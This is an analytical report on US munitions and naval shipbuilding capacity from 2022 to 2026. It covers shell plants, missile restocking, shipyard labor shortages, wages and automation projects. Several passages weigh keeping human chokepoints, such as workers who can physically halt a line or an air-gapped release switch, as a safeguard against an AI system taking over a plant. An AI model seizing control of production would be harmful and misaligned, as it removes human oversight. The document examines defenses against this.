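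General Dynamics will now spend $200 million of its own money and part with Repkon, according to Bloomberg's *General Dynamics Will Spend $200 Million to Reboot Ammo Plant* (2026). It is replacing most of the Turkish equipment with traditional machines like those at Scranton, and plans to have two lines making 20,000 bodies a month, starting in 2027. The company has also brought in Deterrence, a three-year-old firm, to add AI. Cushman's *GD–OTS teams with Deterrence to bring AI to manufacturing facilities* quotes the partners as promising "facility optimisation, intelligent automation, and factory integration", but neither company has explained how this would help to shape steel.

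The plant had too little work for its workers. So few parts reached the inspection stations that workers sat idle, and supervisors banned phones, then crossword books, and took away chairs after some workers fell asleep. This matters for the argument about human chokepoints because more automation could not have raised output at a plant like that, and a rule requiring human inspectors would not have lowered it.

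According to former employees, Repkon withheld the passwords to important equipment, and workers sometimes saw a machine start moving and realized that someone in Turkey was operating it. They tore out hardware to cut the connection. The Army says it has no evidence of sabotage or spying, and the Turkish staff may only have been testing their machines. Still, the workers noticed the remote control and physically stopped it, which is what advocates of human chokepoints hope workers would do if an AI system took over a plant. A law that required only a licensed operator would not guarantee this, because the operator could work remotely.

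### Filling shells with fewer people

Until 2025, a single plant, in Iowa, filled the Army's 155mm shells. The Army paid for two more. General Dynamics runs the plant in Camden, Arkansas, which opened in April 2025 under a $44.9 million contract and should eventually fill 50,000 shells a month. Day & Zimmermann's plant in Parsons, Kansas, opened in April 2026 with $36 million from the Army and a planned output of 12,000 shells a month (Chambers, 2026, *US Army, industry partner open new artillery assembly facility*).

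Camden seems to have gone much further than Parsons in removing people. Urbaniak (2025), in *New production facility opens to streamline Army artillery production*, quotes Ryan Oliver, an Army contracting officer who toured it, as saying that "all of the processes were automated" with "very few operators". General Dynamics, which had never filled this type of shell, chose automation partly to start quickly. Chambers says only that Parsons uses "enhanced automation". Neither account gives a staff number or establishes how many shells Camden actually fills.

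That makes shells per worker impossible to compute for a new filling line, and it is not much easier for an old one, because no staff figure for the Iowa lines has turned up either. TIME put Scranton's workforce at "hundreds". At the March 2026 rate of 15,000 bodies a month, 200 workers would mean 75 bodies each a month and 900 would mean 17, though the workforce may have changed since TIME's visit. Even an exact figure for Scranton could not be compared with Camden's, because Scranton shapes steel and Camden pours explosive. Oliver's impression that Camden needs few people is plausible, but it came from an official who had helped to award the contract.

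Automation is easier to justify for filling shells than for metalworking, because an explosion can kill everyone near the line. The U.S. Army's *Safety key part of Joint Munitions Command's modernization effort* describes a new filling complex at the Iowa plant that will be highly automated and "minimize human exposure to potentially hazardous materials". MSM Group North America won a $635 million contract to build it. A law that put workers back beside the molten TNT would expose them to this danger for a benefit not visible in an ordinary year.

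Legislators could avoid most of that harm by requiring a person to release each batch from a control room behind a blast wall. The worker would be safe there, and he could stop the filling by refusing, provided the line could not run without his signal. Somebody with access to the software might be able to send that signal for him, so the designers would need to put the release on a physical switch that the network cannot reach.

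RAND's suggested ban on fully autonomous operations with hazardous materials would not affect Camden, which keeps some operators. Adding plants may also weaken workers' bargaining position more than adding robots does. While Iowa was the only filling plant, a stoppage there would have halted American production of finished 155mm shells. With Camden and Parsons open, a stoppage in Iowa would only reduce production, even if Iowa never dismissed anyone. The Army had good reasons to want the extra plants, one of which was that a single accident could have halted production just as a strike could.

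France similarly depends on one plant, at an earlier step. KNDS Ammo France's shell plant at La Chapelle-Saint-Ursin, south of Paris, made 30,000 shells in 2022 and now makes 60,000 a year. The defense ministry wants 150,000 in 2029, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armement : la France veut multiplier sa production d'obus par cinq* (2026). That is 12,500 a month, about what the U.S. Army expects from Parsons alone. The state and KNDS will pay for a new installation to cast explosives and two more units to machine the shell bodies and fit their bands. The article gives no staff numbers and no information on how much of the work will be automated.

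The only French company able to make the hollow steel bodies, Les Forges de Tarbes, went into court-supervised receivership on 26 October 2026, less than a month before the ministry announced the expansion. The government was talking to four possible buyers. If none of them keeps the forge open, KNDS will have to find bodies abroad, however modern its own plant is.

### Missiles after the war with Iran

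The American war with Iran in 2026 moved the shortage from shells to missiles. The military used Patriot and THAAD interceptors, which destroy incoming ballistic missiles, and Tomahawk cruise missiles, which strike targets on land. Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'* collects conflicting estimates of how much of the stockpile was used. CNN's sources said the military had used nearly 80 percent of its THAAD interceptors and about half its Patriots. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, estimated that it might have fired up to 67 percent of its Patriots and 48 percent of its THAADs.

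CSIS estimated that the United States had about 2,200 modern Patriot interceptors and 452 THAADs before the war. Its upper estimates would mean about 1,470 Patriots and 217 THAADs were gone, while CNN's shares, applied to the same stocks, would mean about 1,100 and 360. Only CSIS gives a prewar count, but both sets of figures are outsiders' guesses about secret stocks.

Manufacturers have contracts to expand, and Gulf News lists the annual capacity they have and plan to reach:

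| Missile | Capacity a year before expansion | Planned capacity a year |
|---|---|---|
| PAC-3 (a Patriot interceptor) | about 600 | 2,000 by 2030 |
| THAAD | 96 | 400 |
| Tomahawk | about 60 | more than 1,000 |
| SM-6 (a naval interceptor) | about 125 | more than 500 |

Producing 600 Patriots a year would replace 1,470 in about two and a half years if the Pentagon received all of them. Analysts say the Pentagon currently receives about 20 a month, and at that rate replacement would take six years. CSIS expects restocking to take at least three years for Patriot, THAAD and Tomahawk. No THAAD deliveries were due in 2026. President Trump said in November that the country was making more munitions than ever, but Gulf News points out that the contracts he described pay for capacity still under construction.

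### Labor, explosives, rocket motors and contracts

The supply of metal bodies limits production of 155mm shells. The Army expects to be able to fill 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, but its three working metal-parts plants were due to reach only 71,000 bodies a month by September 2026. Without the Mesquite plant, about half of the planned filling capacity would go unused. If robots doubled the number of shells each worker at Camden could fill, the Army would get no more shells, although General Dynamics might need fewer workers.

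Published accounts of the missed target do not cite a labor shortage as a cause. Scranton found enough people for three shifts, and Mesquite had idle workers. Labor could become the limit later if the equipment problems end and the plants all need skilled machinists at once. Automation would then increase output as well as reduce wage costs and improve safety. For now, its labor savings mainly benefit employers.

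The supply of explosives is a separate risk. The Army gave Repkon's American offshoot, since renamed Paligen Technologies, a $435 million contract without competition to build a TNT factory. Paligen says it is wholly separate from Repkon, although the head of the Turkish firm co-founded it. ExecutiveGov's *Eighteen Munitions Plants in the Works, Trump Tells UN* describes another project, at the Blue Grass Army Depot in Kentucky, to make the explosives RDX and HMX with almost $1 billion in federal money. Chemical plants need few workers relative to their output, so the main way to make more explosives is to build more plants. Robots could keep people away from the explosives, but they would probably add little to output.

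Gulf News calls solid rocket motors the biggest constraint on missile production. A motor is a casing full of propellant that workers mix, cast and leave to cure. Machines can mix and inspect faster and more safely than people can, but the propellant still takes time to cure, so making many more motors also requires more casting pits and ovens. The Pentagon has brought in Northrop Grumman as a second supplier of motors for the PAC-3. As with the filling plants, a second supplier means that no single workforce can halt production.

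Short contracts may explain why so few plants were ready. The Pentagon used to buy munitions one year at a time, which gave companies little reason to buy machines that would take a decade to earn back their cost. In 2026 it signed seven-year deals with Lockheed Martin worth $58.6 billion for PAC-3 and $35.3 billion for THAAD, and Lockheed says it will invest more than $8 billion through 2030. Such contracts probably do more for automation than any program labeled as automation, because robots earn back their cost over large, predictable orders. This also applies to the drone factories that new arms firms are building.

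That explanation does not fully account for Mesquite, where money was plentiful and the Army signed quickly, but nobody had first shown that the machines could make the shell. The Army then found it hard to punish the contractor. By 2022 General Dynamics was the only American producer of 155mm metal bodies, and a former official told ProPublica that ending the contract for default would have taken years in court. General Dynamics' munitions unit received $2.5 billion in other awards after the Army stopped work on the two lines.

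*Army Ammunition* (2022), from the congressional audit office GAO, found that the Army buys most of its ammunition through five plants that the government owns and contractors operate. The Army could require a human inspector or human batch release in the operating contracts for those plants without a new law. It could also remove that requirement during another shell shortage.

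## 2022 to 2025: shipyards run short of workers

Unlike the shell plants, American shipyards lacked workers. The shortage hurt submarine construction most. The Navy has bought about two Virginia-class attack submarines a year for most of the past decade. General Dynamics' Electric Boat in Connecticut and Huntington Ingalls Industries' (HII) Newport News Shipbuilding in Virginia build them together. They are also building the larger Columbia class, which will carry nuclear missiles.

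GAO's *Shipbuilding and Repair* (2025) compares the deliveries the Navy planned with those it got. It also covers destroyers, which other yards build.

| Fiscal year | Virginia submarines planned | Delivered | Destroyers planned | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2020 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2021 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2022 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2023 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 11 | 4 | 15 | 7 |

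Four submarines in five years is 0.8 a year. Production has since risen slightly, to an average of 1.1 a year over two years, according to *Challenges Facing the Navy’s and Coast Guard’s Shipbuilding Programs* (Labs, 2026), testimony from the Congressional Budget Office.

The delays have still grown. A Navy review in early 2024 found the Virginias 24 to 36 months late and the first Columbia 12 to 16 months late. By April 2026, Labs put the average Virginia delay at four years. *Navy and Coast Guard Shipbuilding* (Oakley, 2026), GAO's testimony to the same hearing, put the first Columbia at least 18 months late.

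Labs thinks workforce problems are probably the largest of several causes. Daniels, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Outlining the Challenges to U.S. Naval Shipbuilding*, add unstable designs, old facilities, a brittle supply chain and slow adoption of modern production methods. For some ships, more welders would have made little difference. The Navy ordered six Constellation frigates before anyone had finished the basic design, and canceled four of them in November 2025. The yard then laid off a small number of workers during a national shortage. Labor is a more convincing explanation for the slow construction of Virginia-class submarines, because the yards used to build them faster and the submarine tonnage under construction has grown by more than 70 percent since 2014.

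### A quarter of a million workers

The figure most often quoted for the shortage is 250,000. Naval News' *US Navy Seeks to hire 250,000 New Dockyard Workers* quotes John Phelan, then Secretary of the Navy, as saying in January 2026 that shipbuilders and suppliers would need to hire "roughly 250,000 skilled workers" over the next decade. Defense Daily's *Maritime Industrial Base Requires 25,000 New Trade Workers Annually, Navy Says* gives the same number as a yearly rate and reports a Navy official's explanation that it came from models that count retirements and ordinary departures. The figure therefore counts hires, not current vacancies, and most of those hires may only replace people who leave.

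A U.S. Navy statement applies the figure of 250,000 hires to construction and repair "across our public shipyards". That is almost certainly a mistake, because the public shipyards are four government-owned yards that repair nuclear ships, and the whole American shipbuilding industry supports about 110,000 workers, according to Fortune (2025). In the same statement, the Navy expects 70 percent of the industrial workforce to retire within ten years. Phelan's estimate is easier to believe. He said only that a quarter of shipyard workers would be eligible to retire within five years, according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Secretary of the Navy John Phelan says shipbuilders must hire 250,000*.

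GAO, citing a 2024 Pentagon briefing, puts the need at 174,000 new workers over a decade, again including replacements for those who leave. Gilroy (2026) writes in *The Navy's Missing Welders Are Stocking Shelves* that the yards are "174,000 workers short", which treats a decade of hiring as a current shortage.

A yard can reduce the number of workers it needs to hire by keeping more of those it has. An industry of 110,000 that loses 15 percent of its workers a year must hire 165,000 in a decade just to stay the same size. If it lost 10 percent a year, it would need to hire 110,000, or 55,000 fewer.

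New workers are the most likely to leave. In March 2025, Brett Seidle, the Navy's acting acquisition chief, told senators that 50 to 60 percent of first-year employees were quitting or otherwise leaving, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Labs reports much lower rates a year later: voluntary attrition was under 10 percent at Electric Boat and at Bath Iron Works, a destroyer builder in Maine, and about 15 percent at HII's Ingalls yard in Mississippi. These rates cover all workers and exclude dismissals, so they do not contradict Seidle's. But if first-year workers made up a fifth of a yard's workforce and half of them quit, they alone would bring its voluntary attrition to 10 percent. Either the yards now lose a smaller share of their new workers, or they hire fewer, or many of the departures Seidle counted were dismissals.

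### The search for more people

The Navy advertised for shipbuilders at baseball games and NASCAR races. Seidle said that the recruiting website had drawn 16 million hits and 2.5 million applications, and that about 9,700 people were hired in fiscal year 2023, or one for every 258 applications. If those recruits left at the rate he gave, between 3,900 and 4,850 were still in their jobs a year later.

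Gilroy reports that six regional Talent Pipeline Programs have placed more than 15,000 workers with over 500 suppliers since 2021, and that an industry alliance in southeastern New England has trained more than 10,000 people. The pipeline programs place perhaps 3,000 to 4,000 workers a year, about a seventh of the 25,000 the Navy says it needs. The apprentice school at Newport News, founded in 1919, graduates about 200 a year. Gilroy wants the Navy to judge such programs by whether they bring in people new to the industry, since moving a machinist from one supplier to another does not enlarge the workforce.

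Raising wages seems to have worked better, at least for the yards that got the money. In April 2025 the Navy changed a Virginia-class submarine contract to pay for higher wages at the nuclear shipbuilders, and one of them told GAO that recruiting and retention had already improved. Gilroy reports that the Navy, in its May 2026 shipbuilding plan, credits the raises with bringing both yards up to their required hiring rate for 2025 and cutting attrition by two to five percent. If that means percentage points, a yard that had been losing 12 percent of its workers a year would now lose 7 to 10 percent. If it means a proportion of the old rate, the yard would still lose more than 11 percent, and the raises would have done little for retention. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the Navy treats the raises in the plan as a possible model for future spending.

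Raising wages at one shipyard can draw workers away from another. Representatives of a yard that builds Coast Guard ships told GAO that the yard lost several workers in two weeks to a nearby shipyard that had raised wages with the Navy's help. The Coast Guard had no money to fund similar raises.

The other measure was outsourcing. By October 2022, Electric Boat and Newport News could not hire enough people and were sending out work they used to do themselves, according to *Defense firms outsource sub, carrier construction amid labor woes* (Eckstein 2022). Austal, a shipbuilder in Alabama, now builds small submarine sections, installs their equipment and sends them by barge to Electric Boat. Labs counts more than 20 companies doing outsourced submarine work, and says it is not yet clear whether this will raise production. In its May 2026 plan, the Navy aims to raise the share of work done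 away from the main yards from about 10 percent to 50 percent, according to NTD's *US Navy Plans Over 450 Vessels by Early 2030s, First Nuclear-Powered Battleship*. GAO warns that many suppliers are themselves short of workers and space.

Outsourcing also creates more firms whose workers could delay a submarine by stopping work. A submarine needs every one of its sections, so if only one firm builds a section, a stoppage there can hold up the whole boat. The Army's three shell-filling plants, by contrast, can make up for one another's lost output. According to Labs, about 70 percent of the suppliers of critical submarine components already have no competitor. The Navy is paying for second suppliers because it fears that a supplier will fail, but they would also make a stoppage at any one firm less disruptive.

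The Pentagon spent over $5.8 billion on the shipbuilding industry from fiscal year 2014 through 2023 and planned another $12.6 billion through 2028, but GAO found that it had not fully determined whether the spending was effective. These totals cover buildings and machinery as well as workforce programs, so they cannot be used to calculate the cost per recruit. Oakley puts spending on the submarine industry alone at more than $10 billion since fiscal year 2018. In 2022 an admiral described about $3.4 billion for the same purpose through 2027, but the two figures may cover different things. The Pentagon based recent funding requests on two studies, and GAO found that neither compared alternatives or estimated the full cost. Navy officials told GAO that they would need significantly more money but could not say how much.

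### Pay or skills

"I think this is really an issue of wages," Phelan said in November 2025, because people could earn about as much at Amazon or Buc-ee's, a chain of giant gas stations. Seidle also gave pay as the main reason recruits left. Five of the seven yards that build the Navy's main warships told GAO that the gap between their wages and those in service jobs had shrunk. Navy officials said newer workers were leaving for jobs that paid about the same and were easier on the body.

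Others say there are too few skilled workers. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, called shipyard pay competitive and put the average at $62,400 to $83,200. It argued that the obstacle is that schools steer young people toward college and teach them little about trades. A 2021 Pentagon report also found a national shortage of skilled labor.

Gilroy disagrees with both camps, though his title might suggest he sides with Phelan. He thinks the raises have solved the pay problem. The workers he calls missing are cashiers and shop workers who have never worked in a shipyard. They would earn far more as welders but cannot go months without a paycheck while they train. He suggests classes at five in the morning, before the paid shift starts, and a regional body that pays trainees while they learn.

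The wage data are patchy. Gilroy takes national medians for May 2025 from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The figures for Amazon, Buc-ee's and the range of shipyard rates come from a blog post, Bolt Flight's *The Real Crisis Behind America’s Warship Workforce Shortage*, and are less reliable. This report converts the post's hourly rates to annual pay, assuming 2,080 hours of work a year.

| Job | Pay a year | Source |
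|---|---|---|
| Cashier, national median | $33,180 | Gilroy |
| Retail salesperson, national median | $37,310 | Gilroy |
| Buc-ee's, entry-level to team lead | $37,400 to $49,900 | Bolt Flight |
| Amazon warehouse worker, average | about $47,800 | Bolt Flight |
| Shipyard welder, lowest to highest state | $39,500 to $60,300 | Bolt Flight |
| Welder, national median in all industries | $53,750 | Gilroy |
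| Entry-level welder, Newport News, after the raises | about $57,000 | Gilroy |
| Machinist, national median | $58,750 | Gilroy |

Phelan's comparison holds at the bottom of the shipyard pay range, where a welder would earn less than the average Amazon warehouse worker, but no longer at Newport News, where a beginner now earns about $9,000 more. CNAS's average is a poor guide because it presumably includes people with decades of experience, while a recruit deciding whether to stay compares Amazon with first-year pay. A typical cashier would gain about $24,000 a year by becoming a welder at Newport News, so Gilroy's explanation, that she would go months without income, is more plausible in her case than low pay.

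The changes that accompanied higher pay are better evidence than pay levels. Hiring reached its target and attrition fell, which supports Phelan. But at the same time, in April 2025, HII announced that it would step back from hiring beginners and pay for experience, and experienced workers probably quit less often whatever they earn. Attrition at Ingalls had also fallen to about 15 percent before its unions won an immediate raise of at least 18 percent in March 2026 (the terms are in Marine Link's *Union Members Ratify Pay Rise at HII's Ingalls Shipbuilding* (2026)). Some of the improvement must therefore have had causes other than pay.

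Shipyards could be short of skilled workers despite the 2.5 million applications, because applicants are not necessarily trained in a trade. GAO found that a worker takes three to five years to become proficient in a skilled trade, and that at one yard 57 percent of trade workers had less than five years' experience. HII's chief executive, Chris Kastner, told Janes in April 2025, "We can hire," but said his problem was keeping workers. The Coast Guard yard's losses also suggest a shortage. When one yard paid more, it got some of its extra workers from another yard.

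Shipyards account for a small share of national demand for welders. McKinsey's *Anchoring maritime talent* estimates that shipbuilding will need up to 20,000 welders and workers in related trades by 2033, while the American Welding Society projects a need for more than 320,000 welding professionals across the economy by 2030. Yards could probably attract 20,000 people by outbidding other employers, though nuclear work requires clearances and qualifications that limit who can be hired.

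Both explanations are partly right, and low pay probably caused much of the skills shortage. Suppose a yard hires 100 beginners, loses 55 of them in the first year and then loses 10 percent of those left each year. After four years it has 33 proficient workers. If it had lost only 25 in the first year, it would have 55. A yard that paid too little in 2021 is short of experienced welders in 2025, and by then it can only get them quickly by raising pay to hire them away from other employers.

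### Raises, robots and the time they take

If pay is the cause of the shortage, yards can choose between automation and higher wages. An extra $10,000 a year for all 110,000 workers in the industry would cost $1.1 billion before payroll taxes and overtime, compared with the Navy's shipbuilding request of over $65 billion for fiscal year 2027. Yards with contracts priced years ago cannot easily absorb such a raise, which is probably why the Navy had to fund it. Seapower reported that Representative Rob Wittman of Virginia proposed a cheaper fix, which would let contractors draw early on money due at the end of a contract and spend it on wages. Higher pay would also keep people doing the work without a law requiring it.

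If the yards lack experienced workers, a pay raise in 2025 would produce proficient ones between 2028 and 2030, and automation starts to look faster. *How Physical AI Will Rebuild America's Maritime Industrial Base*, a trade column in Marine Link, makes this case for welding robots that adjust to each joint as they work, arguing that even successful recruiting will take years to increase output much. The column promotes the robots but gives no figures for labor savings or installation time. Automation can also be slow, as the Army found at Mesquite.

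By the formula for remaining labor, going from 1.1 submarines a year to 2 with the same workforce would require saving 45 percent of the labor hours in each boat. If welding took up half of the hours, robots would have to do nine-tenths of it, and the true share of welding is probably smaller. With a quarter more workers, the saving needed would fall to 31 percent. Even these savings would be too small for the Navy's whole plan, because the Pentagon estimates that, with the Columbias and the larger new Virginias, the yards must build the equivalent of five older Virginias a year.

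The Navy could also reduce the labor hours a ship needs without waiting for robots. Labs gives the example of a roomier hull, in which workers make fewer bends in pipes and electrical conduit. Keeping the same design from one ship to the next also saves hours, because workers learn from repetition. Neither change would reduce the hours needed to finish submarines already under construction.

Yards can hire and automate at the same time. GAO found that some yards hope to expand their skilled workforce by 80 to 100 percent, about what it would take to reach two submarines a year without automation. Experienced workers would then have thousands more beginners to supervise. Robots could help most at that point by doing routine welding, which would free the people who know how to check it.

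## 2025 to 2026: automated parts factories, planning software and robots in shipbuilding

Robots already do some of the routine welding in American shipyards, but mostly in the first steps of building a ship, where the steel is flat and easy to reach. In 2025 and 2026, the Navy and HII, its largest shipbuilder, paid for or promised to pay for several projects to extend automation. Hadrian, a startup, is setting up automated factories for submarine parts. Palantir, a data-analysis company, is supplying planning software that the Navy calls Ship OS. HII has offered work to two robotics firms if their machines can weld, grind and paint to Navy standards.

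### Flat panels and finished hulls

A shipyard starts with steel plate. On an automated panel line, a conveyor carries the plates to machines that weld them together along straight seams and then weld on stiffeners, the ribs that keep a panel from bending. Every joint lies flat, in a known place, with open space above it. Workers then build the panels into units, three-dimensional blocks of decks and walls. They fit the units with pipes and cables and join them into a hull. At each step the spaces get tighter and the joints vary more.

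Naval Today's *HII, HD Hyundai bring intelligent welding to Ingalls shipyard* (2026) reports that Ingalls, HII's yard in Mississippi, has automated panel lines, robots that make bulkheads (a ship's internal walls) and a welding process that combines a laser with an electric arc. People still do most of the welding by hand in the areas where the yard builds units.

One obstacle is that yards build few copies of each ship. Somebody has to program a conventional robot for each weld, which saves time overall only if the robot repeats the weld many times. If the programming takes ten hours and the robot saves one hour per weld, a plant that makes the weld ten times a day would recover the time on the first day, but a yard that builds two submarines a year, with one such weld in each, would need five years. Panel lines avoid this problem because a single panel contains many nearly identical seams.

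Size is another obstacle. A car body is light enough to move past robots bolted to the floor, but a ship unit can weigh hundreds of tons, so the robot has to be brought to the unit. Each time the robot is set down, its software has to calculate the robot's exact position.

The steel also changes shape during welding. The melted edges of the plates shrink as they cool and pull on the rest of the metal, buckling thin plates and bowing long ones. After a few dozen welds, the next joint may be some millimeters away from its position on the drawing, with a gap that is wider at one end. A welder sees this and adjusts the speed and angle of the torch, but a robot that repeats a stored path lays the metal in the wrong place.

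The worst problem for robots inside a finished hull is lack of space. A welder may have to lie between pipes and watch the joint in a mirror, and an industrial arm does not fit there. Workers would have to carry a smaller machine in through the hatches, clamp it beside the joint and move it after every weld, which could easily take longer than welding by hand. Better cameras and control software help a robot find a joint that has shifted and cut programming time, but they do not solve the lack of space. Shipbuilders therefore try to finish as much work as they can before they close the hull.

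### Welding robots in South Korean yards

South Korean shipyards use portable welding robots on their panel lines and increasingly out in the yard, according to The Maritime Executive's *HII Brings In Robotics for Shipyard Grinding, Blasting and Painting* (2026), and workers there are adopting smaller "cobots" that they carry by hand. Cobots, or collaborative robots, are arms light and slow enough to work beside people without a safety cage.

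In August 2026 HII announced that its Ingalls shipyard would try welding equipment from HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, a South Korean builder of warships, in the unit areas that still rely on hand welding. The equipment recognizes the workpiece, corrects its position while welding and records data for later inspection. Naval Today describes it as "mechanized", and Ingalls' president, Brian Blanchette, said that the trial would extend automation "to a greater share of the workforce". Both descriptions suggest that welders will set up and watch the machines.

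A portable welding machine still needs a welder to carry it to each joint. If each welder can watch two or three machines, the yard needs fewer welders per meter of weld, but the welding still stops when they go home. Published accounts of the Korean robots and the Ingalls trial show that robots can work outside the panel line. They give neither the number of robots nor the number of people employed per ship, so they don't show that a yard with such robots needs far fewer people. Korean yards also build merchant ships in series, which spreads the cost of setting up a robot over more hulls than the U.S. Navy orders.

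### HII's agreements with two robotics firms

HII signed memorandums with Path Robotics in February 2026 and GrayMatter Robotics in April, then signed production agreements with both in August. HII (2026) said it intends to award them up to $900 million of shipbuilding work over seven years. Path could receive up to $600 million of that, according to PortNews' *HII signs seven-year robotics deals worth up to $900m*. The companies have not disclosed a maximum for GrayMatter.

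HII would spend this money on finished steel structures, so the two firms would become suppliers that use their own robots. In the first stage, they must develop automated welding, grinding, blasting, painting, assembly and inspection with HII, show that each process meets Navy standards, and join the processes into one autonomous production line. In the second, HII will start buying from the line if its cost, schedule and quality are good enough. The first orders would be for small steel structures, followed by larger units. The Army did nearly the opposite at Mesquite, where it ordered the production lines first.

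Path's control software, Obsidian, runs welding cells that adjust to each joint. The company has also mounted the system on a four-legged robot that walks to the part, which would help with steel that is too big to move. GrayMatter uses ordinary industrial arms. According to The Maritime Executive, its innovation is software that workers can set up quickly for a new task, without advanced programming skills and without clamping the part in exactly the right place. That makes the arms better suited to short production runs.

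GrayMatter says that its robots grind, blast and coat up to 12 times as fast as skilled workers and cut rework by 95 percent. Even if that is true, the effect on a whole ship depends on the share of the labor those tasks take. If they take 10 percent, a robot 12 times as fast would save about 9 percent of all the hours, and the same workforce could build about 10 percent more. In an interview for *GrayMatter Develops Advanced Robotics for Future-Proof Shipbuilding* (Burgess 2026), GrayMatter's chief executive, Ariyan Kabir, spoke of making workers 10, 20 or 50 times as productive. Under the same assumption, even doing these tasks instantly would raise output by only about 11 percent.

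HII says its shipbuilding throughput rose 14 percent in 2025 and that it wants another 15 percent in 2026, according to Marine Link's *HII Teams with GrayMatter Robotics to Integrate AI into Shipbuilding* (2026). The new robots cannot explain the first increase, because HII had not yet signed with either firm. They will probably contribute little to the second, since both firms were still at the development stage in August. Wage increases, experienced recruits and outsourcing are more likely causes. HII expects to outsource more than 2.5 million hours of work in 2026, which is 30 percent more than in 2025 and roughly a year's work for 1,200 people.

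The agreements would move the work, and decisions about how to do it, out of the shipyard. A law setting minimum staffing for shipyards would not apply to a supplier's autonomous line unless it also covered suppliers. HII also wants to automate inspection on that line, which would remove the people best placed to notice something wrong with a structure. But HII still has to accept each structure before it goes into a ship, and a rule requiring a human inspector at that point would cost it very little.

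### Hadrian's parts factories

Making ship parts avoids most of the obstacles to automating hull construction. A valve body fits inside a machine, can be clamped in place and is finished before it goes into a hull. In March 2026 Hadrian opened Factory 4 in a former railcar plant near Cherokee, Alabama, to make components for Virginia-class and Columbia-class submarines.

The Navy has committed $900 million, and Hadrian is adding $1.5 billion of private capital. According to Defense One's *Navy bets $900M on automated factories to boost submarine production* (2026), the Navy's contract pays for "non-recurring engineering", the one-time work of designing and setting up production, at three factories. The Navy's money came from Congress's 2025 reconciliation bill. Everett (2026), in *Hadrian starts hiring at the Shoals submarine plant*, describes the whole $2.4 billion as going into the Alabama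 building, but Defense One reports that it covers all three factories, which fits the contract better. Everett also reports that Hadrian is building a $360 million production facility at the Alabama site.

Hadrian's goal is to automate 80 percent of the work, including machining, welding, assembly, inspection and testing, and to make the rest simple enough to teach in as little as 30 days. Chris Power, its chief executive, also spoke of 30 to 40 days and of a factory "five to 10 times more productive". The automation and productivity claims are consistent if 80 percent refers to labor hours, because a factory that needs a fifth of the hours produces five times as much per hour. If it refers to the number of production steps, the labor saving could be much smaller, since the steps hardest to automate often take the longest.

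The U.S. Navy's *Advanced Shipbuilding 'Factory of the Future' Opens in Alabama* (2026) calls the plant highly automated but does not repeat the 80 percent or 30-day figures. It puts full-rate production 18 to 24 months after the project's start, including time to qualify the parts under SUBSAFE, the Navy's safety certification program for submarines. Power gave a similar date, about March 2028.

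Hadrian's hiring plan is slower than its production schedule. According to Everett, the company opened its first round of hiring, for managers and engineers, in September 2026. Its target for December was just over 100 employees, and it does not plan to reach 900 until the end of 2029, almost two years after the date for full production. One of the dates will probably slip, although the factory might reach full output with a partial staff.

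A local development agency expects 888 jobs at an average of $35.24 an hour, or about $73,300 a year. A beginning welder at Newport News earns about $57,000, though the $73,300 average includes engineers and managers. In the dispute over whether wages or skills explain the Navy's labor problem, Power blames a lack of trained people, but his factory may offer higher pay as well as shorter training.

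Short training would weaken workers' ability to stop production. Shipyards need three to five years to make a new hire proficient in a trade, so a yard that lost its experienced pipefitters could not replace them quickly. A factory that can train an operator in a month could replace most of its operators within a few months. Hadrian's operators could still halt the factory by walking out, but probably not for long. The technicians who repair the robots would be harder to replace. A law requiring people on the factory floor would do little to preserve workers' ability to stop production unless it also required qualifications that take a long time to earn.

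Phelan said Hadrian's system does "what used to require dozens of suppliers". If so, a stoppage that once delayed one kind of part could now delay many. The Navy would also have fewer management teams to deal with, as would anyone trying to take control of production. Power expects automation to let the company keep machines idle for unexpected orders without having to "hire or fire people".

Hadrian said industry has identified its Alabama plant's products as having the largest effect on submarine schedules, according to Marine Link's *Hadrian Opens Alabama Facility to Support Submarine Production* (2026). Castings, which foundries make by pouring molten metal into molds, are a special difficulty. Power said only four or five small businesses could still do such work, according to The Vanguard USA's *Hadrian Buys Kutztown Foundry, Plans $300M Expansion* (2026). On 16 November 2026 Hadrian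 said it had bought Kutztown Foundry & Machine in Pennsylvania and would invest another $300 million there and add software and automation. Buying a foundry with more than 150 years of industrial history suggests that Hadrian did not think it could build that kind of skill from scratch in time.

The Navy's own submarine supply program is more cautious about the need for new plants, and its August 2026 assessment found that "in many marketspaces, qualified industrial capacity already exists". Power could still be right about castings, which may be one of the markets where capacity is short. Where qualified firms already exist, steadier orders might produce more parts sooner than a new factory would.

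Like the Army at Mesquite, the Navy is taking a risk by paying for a plant before anyone has shown that it can make the product to specification. The Navy's risk is probably smaller, because machining and welding are established processes, while Repkon's flow-forming had never made the American shell, and because private investors are putting in more money than the Navy. But the parts must meet submarine standards, and an automated factory can turn out bad parts quickly if nobody catches a mistake.

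### Ship OS and the planners

On 9 December 2025 Phelan announced a $448 million investment in Ship OS, short for Shipbuilding Operating System. This Palantir software collects data from the separate databases that shipyards and suppliers use. Managers are meant to use it to find bottlenecks, plan work and spot problems early.

The figure the Navy promotes most comes from a trial at Electric Boat, where the software cut submarine schedule planning from 160 manual hours to under 10 minutes, according to the U.S. Navy's *Navy Invests $448 Million in AI and Autonomy to Accelerate Shipbuilding* (2025). At Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, a government repair yard, it cut material reviews from weeks to under an hour. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Hires Palantir to Reorganize Shipbuilding Supply Chain with AI* traces Ship OS to earlier trials at Electric Boat and Newport News, which the BlueForge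 Alliance funded. The Navy credited those trials with saving hundreds of hours.

The jobs affected are office jobs. At Electric Boat they are the planners who decide which crew does what and in what order, and at Portsmouth they are probably the engineers and quality staff who decide whether material is fit for use. Producing a schedule in ten minutes does not reduce the work of welders, pipefitters or electricians.

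If planners repeated the 160-hour task every week, the software would directly save about 8,300 hours a year, roughly the work of four people. That is less than a tenth of one percent of the about 13 million labor hours needed to build a basic Virginia-class submarine. Better schedules would save far more if they kept skilled workers from waiting for parts or for another crew to finish. If poor planning wasted 2 percent of the submarine's labor, avoiding that waste would save 260,000 hours.

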